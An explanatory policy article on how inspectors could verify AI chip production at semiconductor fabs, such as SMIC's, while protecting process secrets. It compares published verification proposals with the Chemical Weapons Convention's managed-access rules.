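# Managed access and the protection of process secrets in inspections of semiconductor fabs

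## What inspectors would check in a semiconductor fab and what the fab keeps secret

Managed access is inspection under negotiated limits. The site may hide what is irrelevant to compliance, as long as it can still show that it complies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, includes rules for managed access, partly because chemical companies did not want inspectors to learn their production methods. An international agreement on AI chips would raise the same worry for semiconductor fabs, the factories that make chips on discs of silicon.

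Inspectors under such an agreement would confirm that the chips have the properties it requires (usually called governance features), such as a unique identifier or a security module. They would also check that the number of chips matches the number declared by the inspected state, meaning the state on whose territory the fab stands. Both checks concern the product, but the fab's most valuable secrets concern how it makes the product, and the machines and screens that hold them are in rooms an inspector might want to enter. No agreement of this kind is in force.

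### From wafer to finished chip

Chip making starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a guide by Li from the Dutch machine maker ASML, describes the steps that follow. One machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and another coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive substance. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a reticle, a plate that holds the pattern for a layer of the chip, printing a smaller copy of the pattern onto the resist. The fab washes away part of the resist and uses gases or a chemical bath to etch the film underneath. It may also fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how well parts of it conduct electricity. Then it strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer.

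A chip has dozens of layers. Making the chip takes thousands of steps, according to Li, and can take more than three months. The full sequence of steps is the process flow. The settings for a single step, such as temperature, pressure, gas flow and time, are its process recipe.

By the end, the wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies, each with enough silicon for one chip. The fab tests the dies electrically while they are still joined together. Samsung's introduction to chip making says that defective dies are marked with a dot of ink and later discarded. The share of dies that work is the yield.

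A diamond saw cuts the wafer into separate dies, which then go to packaging. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* describes this second half of manufacturing. A machine attaches one or more dies to a base that will connect them to the rest of a computer, seals the gap with epoxy and adds a lid that spreads heat. The packaged chips then undergo high voltage and heat to weed out weak ones, a full electrical test and a simulation of customers' use. Intel ships those that pass. It does all this in assembly and test factories, which are separate from its fabs.

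### Where a governance feature appears, and where to count

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty mechanisms that policy proposals rely on. Several are physical properties of a chip, created at different points in the manufacturing sequence.

| Governance feature | When it first exists | When someone can first test it |
|---|---|---|
| Security block in the circuit, with any key hardwired into it | When the fab has printed the layers that form it | Wafer test |
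| Unique key burned into fuses on the die | When a machine writes it, at wafer test or later | Straight after writing |
| Identifier derived from tiny random differences between dies | When the circuit is complete | Wafer test |
| Tamper-proof enclosure with its own monitoring processor | Packaging or later | Final test or later |

The features vary considerably in maturity. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that first shipped in 2022, already has keys fused onto it during manufacture, while Ansari judges that hardware off-switches still need research and development. The features can also be very small. In one off-switch design that Ansari describes, each security block has about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would equal less than 1% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

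The pattern of a security block is on the reticles before any wafer is processed. An inspector could look for the block there, but would also see the rest of the chip's design. Testing a powered die reveals much less about the design, but it also proves less, because the security block can respond correctly even if another circuit bypasses it.

Inspectors can count chips most easily after the final test, when each chip is packaged separately and can carry a serial number. Counting wafers as they leave the fab is a poor substitute. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, but the number that work depends on the yield, which fabs keep secret because it reveals their costs and real output. A chip may also contain more than one die.

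### A running case: the Ascend 950

One example is a fab owned by SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's biggest contract chipmaker, that makes dies for Huawei's Ascend 950. The Ascend 950 is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the calculations AI systems need. According to the research institute Epoch AI, each one contains two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres, which SMIC makes on N+3, its densest process in mass production. N+3 belongs to the "7-nanometre class", an industry label for a generation of chip technology. Smaller numbers mean denser chips, and the leading fabs elsewhere are at 3 and 2 nanometres.

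Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About 1.07 million would be Ascend 950s, which implies about 2.1 million working compute dies, and the other 430,000 would be the older 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from Taiwan's TSMC, and in Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its stock of foreign parts this year. So even a perfect count of SMIC's output would not match the number of Ascend chips Huawei ships, and inspectors would have to account for imports and old stock to reconcile the two figures.

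SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China (Ma, November 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). The company expects the supply chain for AI chips to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

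A new American rule is likely to add to the queue. According to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报), foreign fabs could previously make chips of 16 nanometres and below for Chinese designers without a licence if the fab or an approved packaging company certified that the chip had no more than 30 billion transistors. That route closed to Chinese designers on 19 November 2026. A new design without an American export classification must now wait for case-by-case approval or move to a production line in mainland China.

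SMIC is also losing its position as the only Chinese company at this level. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker, will reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The two developments mean that an inspectorate would have more fabs to visit, with more customers' work inside each one.

### What a buyer can learn, what stays inside, and what the accounts leave out

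Anyone with a laboratory can take apart a chip that is on sale and learn its circuit layout, dimensions and materials. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reported on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor from the N+3 line that showed how densely SMIC can now pack transistors. Teardowns can also reveal things that a company would rather not discuss. One found TSMC dies and South Korean memory inside the Ascend 910C, and Epoch AI describes part of Huawei's foreign supply as smuggled. A fab loses little if an inspector learns such facts about a chip already on the market. It has more to lose if the chip is one that Huawei has not yet released, or that goes only to a government data centre, because rivals cannot buy one.

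The process secrets that stay in the fab are its recipes, process flow, tool settings, and records of which defects occur and what fixed them. A competitor would most like to have these, but could not work them out from the finished chip alone, for reasons the etching example below explains.

Fabs also keep some business figures secret. SMIC publishes its revenue and overall utilization rate, but outsiders have to estimate how many advanced wafers it makes, how many of the dies work and who gets them, and their estimates vary widely. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cited sources in February 2026 who put the whole country's advanced output below 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated SMIC's advanced capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and called that conservative.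 One figure is for output and the other for capacity, and they may define "advanced" differently, but a gap that wide suggests that the true number is well hidden. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not describe any of its facilities as "advanced". On yield, the market researcher TrendForce cites an estimate of around 20% for N+3.

This is awkward for a treaty, because a declaration of how many accelerators a fab has produced is a business figure of the kind that SMIC now withholds.

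### What one recipe contains

Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, studied how engineers find a recipe. All of them worked at Lam Research, an American company that makes etching machines. Their test case was etching a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide, one of the many steps in making a chip. They used a simulator calibrated on existing data because real wafers would have been too expensive and too variable for a fair contest.

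The recipe has 11 inputs, including the chamber pressure, the wafer temperature, the flow of each gas, and the radio-frequency power that turns the gas into plasma, a mixture of charged and reactive particles that etches the film. The inputs interact. For example, the fluorocarbon gases remove silicon dioxide but also deposit a Teflon-like layer that protects the sides of the hole, and oxygen thins that layer. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of step, adds the timing of the power pulses.

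The simulator scored the resulting hole on six measurements, including its width at the top, how much it narrows and how far it bulges. Someone who cuts open a finished chip can measure the same things under an electron microscope. Working back from the hole to the recipe is much harder, because many different recipes produce an acceptable hole. Some of the evidence is also gone by then, because the fab has stripped off the resist and pumped out the gases.

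Finding a working recipe from scratch is expensive. Kanarik and colleagues tried 35,000 random recipes and estimated that each had a 0.003% chance of working. They charged $1,000 for each recipe tried and another $1,000 for each batch, in line with actual costs. The best human, an engineer with more than seven years' experience, reached the target for $105,000. An algorithm that they let keep running without human help needed $739,000. These costs are for a single step, and they say a chip takes hundreds of specialised steps, nearly half of which use plasma.

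Although the study was not about secrecy, it suggests that an outsider could benefit from much less than the full recipe. When the expert only narrowed the range of each setting, a random recipe's chance of success rose from 0.003% to 0.27%. That is about ninety times higher, though the multiple is imprecise because the lower figure rests on roughly one success. A fab that blurred the exact values on a screen but left the ranges legible would give away a good part of what its engineers had worked out.

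A copy of an etching machine's logs would show the settings the fab used and give a fair idea of how well they worked. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) describes what such a machine records during each run: gas flow, power, pressure and temperature over time, often with measurements of the light that the plasma gives off. The paper aims to predict from those records how deep the etch went at 89 points across the wafer.

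### Why an inspector would enter the fab at all

If inspectors can test and count finished chips after packaging, they need to visit the fab mainly to detect chips that the inspected state doesn't present. A state that wanted undeclared accelerators could run extra wafers on the same machines, with reticles that leave out the security block, and send the wafers to an undeclared packaging plant. Tests on the declared chips would not reveal this.

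The case for checking at the fab is that it would be more complete. Wafers can go to any number of packaging plants, but they all have to come out of one of the few fabs that can make them. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide for chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023. This doesn't by itself settle whether inspectors must go inside or could watch the exits.

Inside the fab, an inspector needs information about the product but can also see information about the process. Screens show recipes, and the types of machine and the order in which wafers move through them reveal parts of the process flow. Labels on the wafer carriers may identify customers. Product and process information cannot always be separated, so managed access takes more than covering one and showing the other.

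Inspectors would need some of the facts that the fab keeps secret, however. For example, the number of lithography machines limits how many wafers the fab can process, so an inspector would want it to judge whether the declared output is plausible. That number would also largely answer the question of capacity, on which Nikkei Asia's sources and SemiAnalysis disagree. Yield is another example, because inspectors would need it to calculate how many chips to expect from a given number of wafers. The parties would have to negotiate how precisely the inspector learns such facts, since hiding them altogether would defeat the inspection.

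### Whose secrets they are

Four parties have something to lose when an inspector walks in, and they don't all want the same things covered.

A fab keeps its recipes, process flow, defect data and yield secret. These are worth more than usual to SMIC because it cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and has had to develop methods for reaching the 7-nanometre class with older equipment. According to Nikkei Asia's sources, SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song, has advised on how to repeat the Shanghai plant's approach in Beijing.

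The fab's customers are the companies that design the chips. TrendForce lists Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu as users of SMIC's N+2 process, the generation before N+3. These rivals all trust SMIC with their unreleased designs and order volumes. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) counts 15 companies competing for the same production lines. An inspection that concerned only the Ascend 950 could still expose the other companies' work. *Innovations in advanced processes and systems for semiconductor manufacturing* (Shih, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes customer trust as one of the foundations of the industry, so a fab has its own commercial reasons to protect its customers' secrets.

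Tool suppliers also have secrets at stake, and they are easy to overlook because they may not be present at the inspection. Their machines contain know-how that they guard even from people who work with them. Kanarik and colleagues hid the simulator's inner program from the engineers in their contest, partly to prevent reverse engineering. A Chinese fab's suppliers include foreign companies and domestic ones that are trying to replace them. A foreign competitor or export-control office would learn a good deal from seeing which Chinese machines SMIC relies on for which steps.

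The inspected state also has an interest in keeping its toolmakers' progress secret, because that progress shows how well it could withstand tighter export controls. It has policy secrets as well. According to Nikkei Asia, China's central and local governments help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets, with Huawei first in line. A list of SMIC's customers and volumes would therefore reveal the government's priorities. The state would sign the agreement and its officials would escort the inspectors, but many of the secrets on the factory floor would belong to companies, some of them foreign, that were not parties to it.

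## Published proposals for inspecting fabs

Since 2023, researchers have published several proposals for sending inspectors into fabs, usually in a few pages of a longer work on verifying AI agreements. The proposals give some detail on what inspectors should look for, but much less on what a fab could keep hidden from them.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) contains one of the fullest lists of verification measures. Baker imagines an agreement under which states register their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and works out how inspectors could catch a state that cheated. Most of the methods come from nuclear treaties. Baker describes them to show that such checks could work, and says the design is not a policy suggestion.

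### Counting what a fab makes

A state could hide chips by under-reporting what a declared fab produces. To catch this, Baker suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, tracking the fab's purchases of materials, and using portal monitoring, a continuous check of what leaves a site through its exits. A state could also install undeclared machines in a declared fab. Inspectors would have to go inside to look for them, and compare the building with its declared layout to find hidden rooms. If the state built an entire secret fab, the other side would rely on satellites, suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections, which one state requests at short notice because it suspects another of a breach.

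Baker does not specify what the instruments would record, which affects how much they would reveal. A sensor that registers each wafer entering a machine reveals the fab's output and little else. A power meter could reveal more. Radio-frequency power is one of the settings in an etching recipe, so a second-by-second power trace from an etching machine could contain part of the recipe. A daily total would probably be harmless, but it would measure output less precisely.

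Inspectors could also estimate production from a walk through the building, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The floor area or the number of lithography machines would put an upper limit on output. The type of machine would show what kind of chip the fab can make. For example, they say ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines are needed for the latest generation of chips.

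This method is hard to apply to SMIC, which makes dies for the Ascend 950 without extreme-ultraviolet machines. An inspector who found none could not conclude that the fab was harmless. The number of lithography machines is also harder to interpret. Fabs with older equipment often print a single fine layer in several passes, so to work out how many wafers the machines can handle, an inspector would need to know the number of passes, which is part of the process flow.

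Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Under Article VI, an international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chips from fabrication until their installation in a declared data centre. The monitoring would cover fabs that make processors or memory, and plants that test, package and assemble the chips. A factory that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

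The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Any rules on covering screens or restricting inspectors' routes would presumably go there, so the annex would settle most of what a fab owner cares about. The owner would negotiate it from a weak position, since a fab without acceptable monitoring could not make any AI chips.

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to distinguish AI chips from others, such as smartphone chips, by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. Inspectors would not see the memory in a processor fab, because it consists of separate dies that a packaging plant adds later. The matrix circuits are on the processor die, but an inspector would have to examine its layout to recognise them, and that layout is the customer's secret.

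If monitoring proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning the production of new AI chips. Inspectors would still need access to confirm that the fabs were making only other kinds of chip. The ban could be worse for confidentiality than monitoring, since inspectors would turn their attention to customers whose products the agreement doesn't restrict.

### Checking that the chips have the agreed features

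Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors examine a sample of chips for the required features, "potentially midway through production". A sample taken at that stage would put more of the fab's process secrets at risk than a sample of finished chips. A half-processed wafer may still carry resist, or have exposed surfaces that later steps will cover, and either could give clues to the recipe.

Baker proposes that inspectors choose finished chips at random and check them for tampering, including soon after production. A two-sentence footnote considers inspecting the chip-making machines instead of the chips, to verify that the machines are built to put the required features into the chips. Baker thinks this might be much harder technically, be more disruptive, and raise "stronger information security concerns".

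*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for the British government's research agency ARIA, describes the closest supervision of these proposals. It would apply to factories that make and install guarantee processors, which are security chips that would accompany AI chips and either prove that users were following agreed rules or enforce those rules. Cameras would run continuously in these factories, and each major bloc would keep a representative on site. Locks on the machines could prevent the fab from making any other design without authorisation from an international body. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and would test a small random sample, such as one in a thousand, much more thoroughly, including detailed imaging of some of the chips. Staff would undergo background checks for links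 to intelligence agencies.

For fabs that make the AI chips themselves, Aarne and Petrie propose only random visits, in which inspectors would check that the production lines were not making unregistered AI chips and that registered machines were where they should be.

The heavier measures suit a factory that makes one simple chip to a published design, and Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open-source designs. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also published by MIRI, that the security processor could be much less powerful than a cutting-edge AI chip. An older production line with fewer secrets might therefore be enough.

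The same measures would suit SMIC's fab poorly, because it makes many designs for rival customers. Each change of product on a locked machine would require permission, so the international body would learn who was making what, and when. It is also unclear what the locks would check. A lock on a lithography machine could perhaps recognise approved reticles. An etching machine has no reticle, so its lock would presumably have to recognise approved recipes, which someone would have to approve.

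Inspectors can review a chip's design separately from the factory. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could evaluate chip designs under strict information security, then confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes checking finished hardware by comparing new devices with known ones, or by removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning them. Neither method requires a visit to the fab, but the designer has to disclose more, because states that don't trust the designer must check the design itself for backdoors as well as check that the chip matches it.

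### What the proposals offer on secrets

Researchers in this field know that openness can conflict with security. The contents list of *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes a "transparency-security tradeoff" among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. But most of the concrete protections in these proposals are for data centres, where AI chips run.

The proposals cover the secrets of AI chip users more fully than those of chipmakers. Article VII of the MIRI draft, on chip use, allows sensitive data centres to have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, which amounts to a form of managed access. Article VI, on chip production, has no equivalent. Aarne and Petrie want assurance that cameras in data centres will not leak information about the computations there, but they add no such condition when they propose cameras in fabs.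 Baker's summary discusses at some length how to protect the data and software of people who use AI chips. The likely reason for the imbalance is that these researchers have a background in AI policy, where the secrets people worry about are AI models and their training data.

In a table of limitations, Wasil and colleagues write that fab inspections are invasive and "pose threats to intellectual property". They also note that chip making is so complex that inspectors without highly specialised expertise may miss violations. The complementary measure they list is chip location tracking, which inspectors could start during the visit. Tracking would help to follow the chips afterwards, but it would not protect the fab's intellectual property.

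The two limitations also make each other worse. A former process engineer would be more likely to catch a violation than an inspector who doesn't understand etching, but would also learn more from a screen full of settings and be better able to carry that knowledge to a competitor.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Oxford, surveys ways to attack a chip between design and manufacture, and the available countermeasures. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and argues for several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. It also addresses the industry's secrecy more directly, proposing neutral third-party verification authorities and ways to share data while preserving privacy.

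A neutral authority would keep SMIC's recipes away from inspectors employed by the American government. However, SMIC would have to trust the authority's staff not to pass on what they learned or later take a job with a competitor. Neutral experts may also be hard to find, because so many in the industry have worked for a handful of firms. Sharing data lets the fab decide in advance exactly what leaves the building, but because the fab also produces the data, someone has to check independently that the data are true.

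### What the feasibility ratings rest on

Four of the proposals contain some judgement of how practical all this is.

| Proposal | Judgement | Main support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | The whole monitoring system looks highly reliable, tentatively | The record of similar methods in nuclear arms control |
| Wasil and colleagues | The expertise exists, but not the standards to inspect against | Inspections under the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties |
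| Scher and Thiergart | "High" feasibility, in under a year | A quick estimate by the authors |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring existing production is "quite feasible" | The small number of suppliers, plus missile and nuclear treaties |

Scher and Thiergart give a rating of "high" to physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, with human inspectors, cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees. By "high" they mean that they know of no major technological hurdle. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the 9/11 attacks, call their assumptions very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Their tables list earlier research for many other entries, but none for fab inspections.

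If SMIC or the Chinese government refused entry to protect trade secrets, this scheme would probably count the refusal as a lack of political will, but the rating assumes that the will exists. The rating therefore suggests that inspectors could enter a fab without any new technology, but it doesn't show that the fab could let them in without losing its secrets. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was not yet enough political will for an agreement like theirs.

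The same tables suggest that inspectors might be ready before there is much for them to inspect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that unique chip identifiers that could withstand an adversary would take one to three years, and that the flexible guarantee mechanisms Aarne and Petrie have in mind would take two to five.

Scher and colleagues offer the best evidence specific to chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. This concentration is a good reason to think that inspectors could find and cover all the relevant fabs, but it is little help in predicting what would happen inside them. The evidence also fits the Western supply chain better than the Chinese one, as Scher and colleagues partly acknowledge.

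The proposals rely on analogies to other inspections for the inside of the fab. Wasil and colleagues cite inspections of chemical plants, which involve commercial secrets, and the test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force and concerns suspected nuclear explosions. Scher and colleagues cite a missile treaty under which inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a factory. They concede that chips are harder to inspect, because it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip does.

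Baker estimates that interruptions from inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost at most about 0.006% of the world's economic output, compared with about 0.002% for the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear power plants. The estimate assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, for example by monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines. Nobody has established that they can, and Baker writes that the costs could be much higher if they can't. SMIC has been running at over 90% of capacity, so it would have little slack to make up for a stoppage.

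None of the four judgements is based on a trial inspection of a fab, and a trial seems the obvious way to improve on them. Even a mock inspection at a willing company could show whether an inspector can still count wafers after an escort has covered the recipe screens.

### The case for staying out of the fab

Some researchers would avoid the problem by making it unnecessary to trust the chips. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes using mostly off-the-shelf equipment to monitor AI chips already installed in data centres. The system requires no newly designed chips and no agreement between rivals on whose chips are safe.

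*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the traffic into and out of a group of AI computers. Devices on all the cables to the outside world compute hashes, short fingerprints of the data. The other state receives only the fingerprints, which don't reveal the data. Later it can pick some of them and demand the original data. The data centre then has to feed that data into a secure facility, which checks that it matches the fingerprints and reports only whether the activity complied with the rules. Each side checks the results with processors it trusts. The only parts that both must trust are simple optical components, which either side can take apart.

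Cankaya also gives a reason to doubt that inspectors could certify a chip even with full access. Researchers have shown that a chip can be sabotaged by changing only the charged atoms that a fab fires into the silicon. This leaves the circuit's layout the same, and the change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. A fab could therefore expose its secrets to inspectors and still fail to convince a suspicious rival that its chips had not been sabotaged.

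Aarne and Petrie suggest another option that would not depend on mutual trust. Each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and every AI device would carry both. If the processors' outputs differed, the device would lock itself. Each bloc would need to trust only its own fab, although both would still have to trust the tamper-proof enclosure around the processors. In their illustration, the second processor would raise the cost of security hardware from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip.

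These ideas weaken the argument for inspecting a fab to check governance features, but they do much less to weaken the argument for inspecting it to count chips. Cankaya's system can only monitor data centres that the other side knows about, and Cankaya treats secret ones as an important problem outside the scope of the design. If SMIC made extra dies and Huawei installed the resulting chips in an undeclared building, that building would have no recording device. The system also moves the intrusion from fabs to the monitored data centres, which guards or cameras would have to watch continuously.

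Another option is to work through the fab companies. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung could help confirm that new chips do not come from banned research, since they can see much of their customers' designs. Independent teardowns could check the companies' reports. This could work well when the company is willing and the suspected cheat is one of its customers. The evidence would be weak if the suspect were the Chinese state, which has influence over SMIC. Teardowns are also limited to chips that someone hands over or sells.

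The case for staying out of fabs depends largely on how many hidden chips an agreement can tolerate. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with computing power equal to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s. They are unsure about data centres equal to 1,000 H100s, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Epoch AI estimates production of about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, so diverting 1% would supply a hidden site with more than 10,000 chips. The comparison is rough, because an Ascend 950 is not equal to an H100 and a careful cheat would spread the chips over several buildings.

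If an agreement only has to prevent very large secret data centres, satellites and spies might be enough, and inspectors might not need to enter fabs. The MIRI draft sets a far lower limit, requiring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Intelligence services are unlikely to find clusters that small on their own, so inspectors would need an accurate count of new chips from the fabs.

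## What the Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected site hide

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves the details of fab monitoring to an annex that nobody has written. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out its detailed inspection rules in annexes, which are as legally binding as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The Verification Annex governs how inspectors work, and the Confidentiality Annex governs how they treat what they learn. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

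The Convention's negotiators faced a problem much like that of inspecting a fab. A plant that makes pesticides may be able to make nerve agents on the same equipment. Inspectors therefore need to see the equipment, but the company's most valuable secret may be how it runs that equipment.

### A challenge inspection from start to finish

A state can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another state's territory, including at undeclared sites. The request has to describe the suspected breach and name the point of entry, such as an airport, where the inspectors will arrive. Under Article IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, can stop a frivolous or abusive request if three quarters of its members vote against the inspection within 12 hours. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

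No inspector may be a citizen of either state. The accusing state can send an observer, who sees only what the inspected state allows. Part X of the Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets these time limits:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The inspected state learns which site it is | At least 12 hours before the inspectors' planned arrival at the point of entry |
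| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
| The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
| The inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival |
| Talks about the perimeter end | 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site |
| The inspectors get access inside | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours at most, unless the state agrees to more |

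If the two sides can't agree on a perimeter, the state's version applies. But that perimeter has to contain the whole area the inspectors asked for, and the state has to provide access within that area whichever perimeter is used.

SMIC's fab would presumably be a declared site under a chip agreement. Under the Convention, inspectors must reach the perimeter of most declared sites within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and they get access after a briefing of no more than three hours, whereas an undeclared site can keep them out for four and a half days.

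Wafers take months to process, so a state could not finish a hidden batch in either period, but it could remove one. The state doesn't have to log any vehicles until 12 hours after the inspectors arrive, which can be a full day after it learns which site they will visit. Once at the site, the inspectors can film the exits and check departing vehicles, but Part X exempts people on foot and personal passenger cars.

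That exemption would be a serious gap at a fab, though it may be tolerable for chemicals that a state would have to move by the tonne. One person can lift a standard carrier, which holds 25 wafers. With about 140 dies per wafer and the 20% yield that TrendForce cites for N+3, a carrier of finished wafers would contain about 700 working Ascend 950 dies, enough for 350 accelerators. By comparison, the MIRI draft's threshold for declaring a cluster is 16 H100s.

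Chemical inspectors can also take wipe and soil samples, which may contain traces of an agent after the agent has been removed. A hidden batch of accelerators would leave no such trace if the fab made it with the same recipes as the declared batches. Once the wafers had left, the best remaining evidence would be the fab's own records, and many of those are secret.

### The protective measures, and how they would work in a fab

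Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate how much access the inspectors get. Part X gives a non-exhaustive list of seven measures that the state may take to protect information "not related to chemical weapons". Nobody has tested these measures in a fab, so any account of how they would work there is inference.

Removing sensitive papers from offices is the simplest measure. A fab could clear away printed process flows, defect reports and customers' orders in a few hours, but this would protect little, because fabs keep most of this information on computers. If the fab removed papers the inspectors needed, such as wafer shipping records, it would have to offer a substitute.

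Two of the seven entries concern shrouding, which means covering equipment or displays so that inspectors can be near them without seeing them. A fab could easily cover the screens on its etching machines and the labels on its wafer carriers. It might also cover the labels on gas cylinders and bottles of resist, which could reveal ingredients. Whole machines would be harder to cover, because the air in a fab has to be almost free of dust. The covers could not shed particles or block the airflow, and running machines would still need deliveries of wafers. Covers would also not hide the order in which wafers visit the machines. Inspectors would also need to count the lithography machines.

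The state may also log off computers and turn off "data indicating devices". A fab could not do this literally without stopping production, because computers run the machines and decide where each wafer goes next. It could instead leave the software running and blank the displays, except those needed for safety, such as toxic gas alarms. The larger difficulty is that the computers holding the recipes also hold the best record of how many wafers the fab has processed, so inspectors would want some way to get that number from them.

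The inspected state can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products, so inspectors learn nothing else from the samples about what the plant makes. This looks like the most promising measure for chips, since a tester could in principle report only whether a chip has the agreed security module. Such a tester would be an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows only an agreed result.

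The result would prove less for a chip than for a chemical, because a nerve agent is the same molecule whoever makes it, while each chip designer may build a security module differently. The method also requires a die that the inspector can power up. To check the circuit itself, someone would have to build a device that examines an image of it without showing the inspector the customer's design.

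With random selective access, the inspectors choose a given number or percentage of buildings, and the state doesn't know in advance which ones. The same principle can apply to a building's contents. Choosing buildings at random would be of little use at a site with only one or two fabs, but inspectors could choose wafer carriers instead. Suppose a fab has 1,000 carriers and 10 of them hold undeclared wafers. An inspector who checks 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them. The inspector would have to check about 260 for a 95% chance. The carriers would also have to stay in place during the check, or the fab could move the ten to avoid inspection.

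Random selection would keep most customers' wafers out of sight. It would protect recipes much less, because a fab has many machines doing the same step, and an inspector who saw the settings on one would probably know the settings on the rest.

In exceptional cases the inspected state can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. A fab might let one person into the lithography area while the others waited outside. Fewer people would then know its secrets, and a leak would be easier to trace, but the team would have to rely on one person's account. To protect the recipes, that person could be someone who can count the machines but can't interpret their settings.

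### The duty to show compliance another way

A state that hides an object or room from inspectors must make "every reasonable effort" to show that the object or room has nothing to do with the suspected breach. Part X suggests doing this by lifting part of a shroud or letting the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The state can cite national security or constitutional limits on searches to restrict access, but not to conceal a violation.

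Lifting part of a cover could work well for a fab's equipment, since an escort could show enough of a machine to establish that it is an etcher and not an undeclared lithography machine. Quantities are harder to verify. If a computer is off limits, the escort could run an agreed query in front of the inspectors and show them only the number of wafers processed for each registered chip design. Since the fab controls the computer, the inspectors would have to compare the number with something the fab can't edit, such as the carriers on the factory floor. Even if the two matched perfectly, the inspectors would learn little about wafers that left the fab a month earlier.

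The phrase "not related to chemical weapons" would also cause difficulty if a chip treaty copied it. A chemical company's customer list usually has little to do with whether the company is making nerve agents, but a fab's secrets, such as its yield and number of lithography machines, do bear on compliance. The phrase would therefore protect recipes fairly well but leave the fab without clear grounds for hiding its yield.

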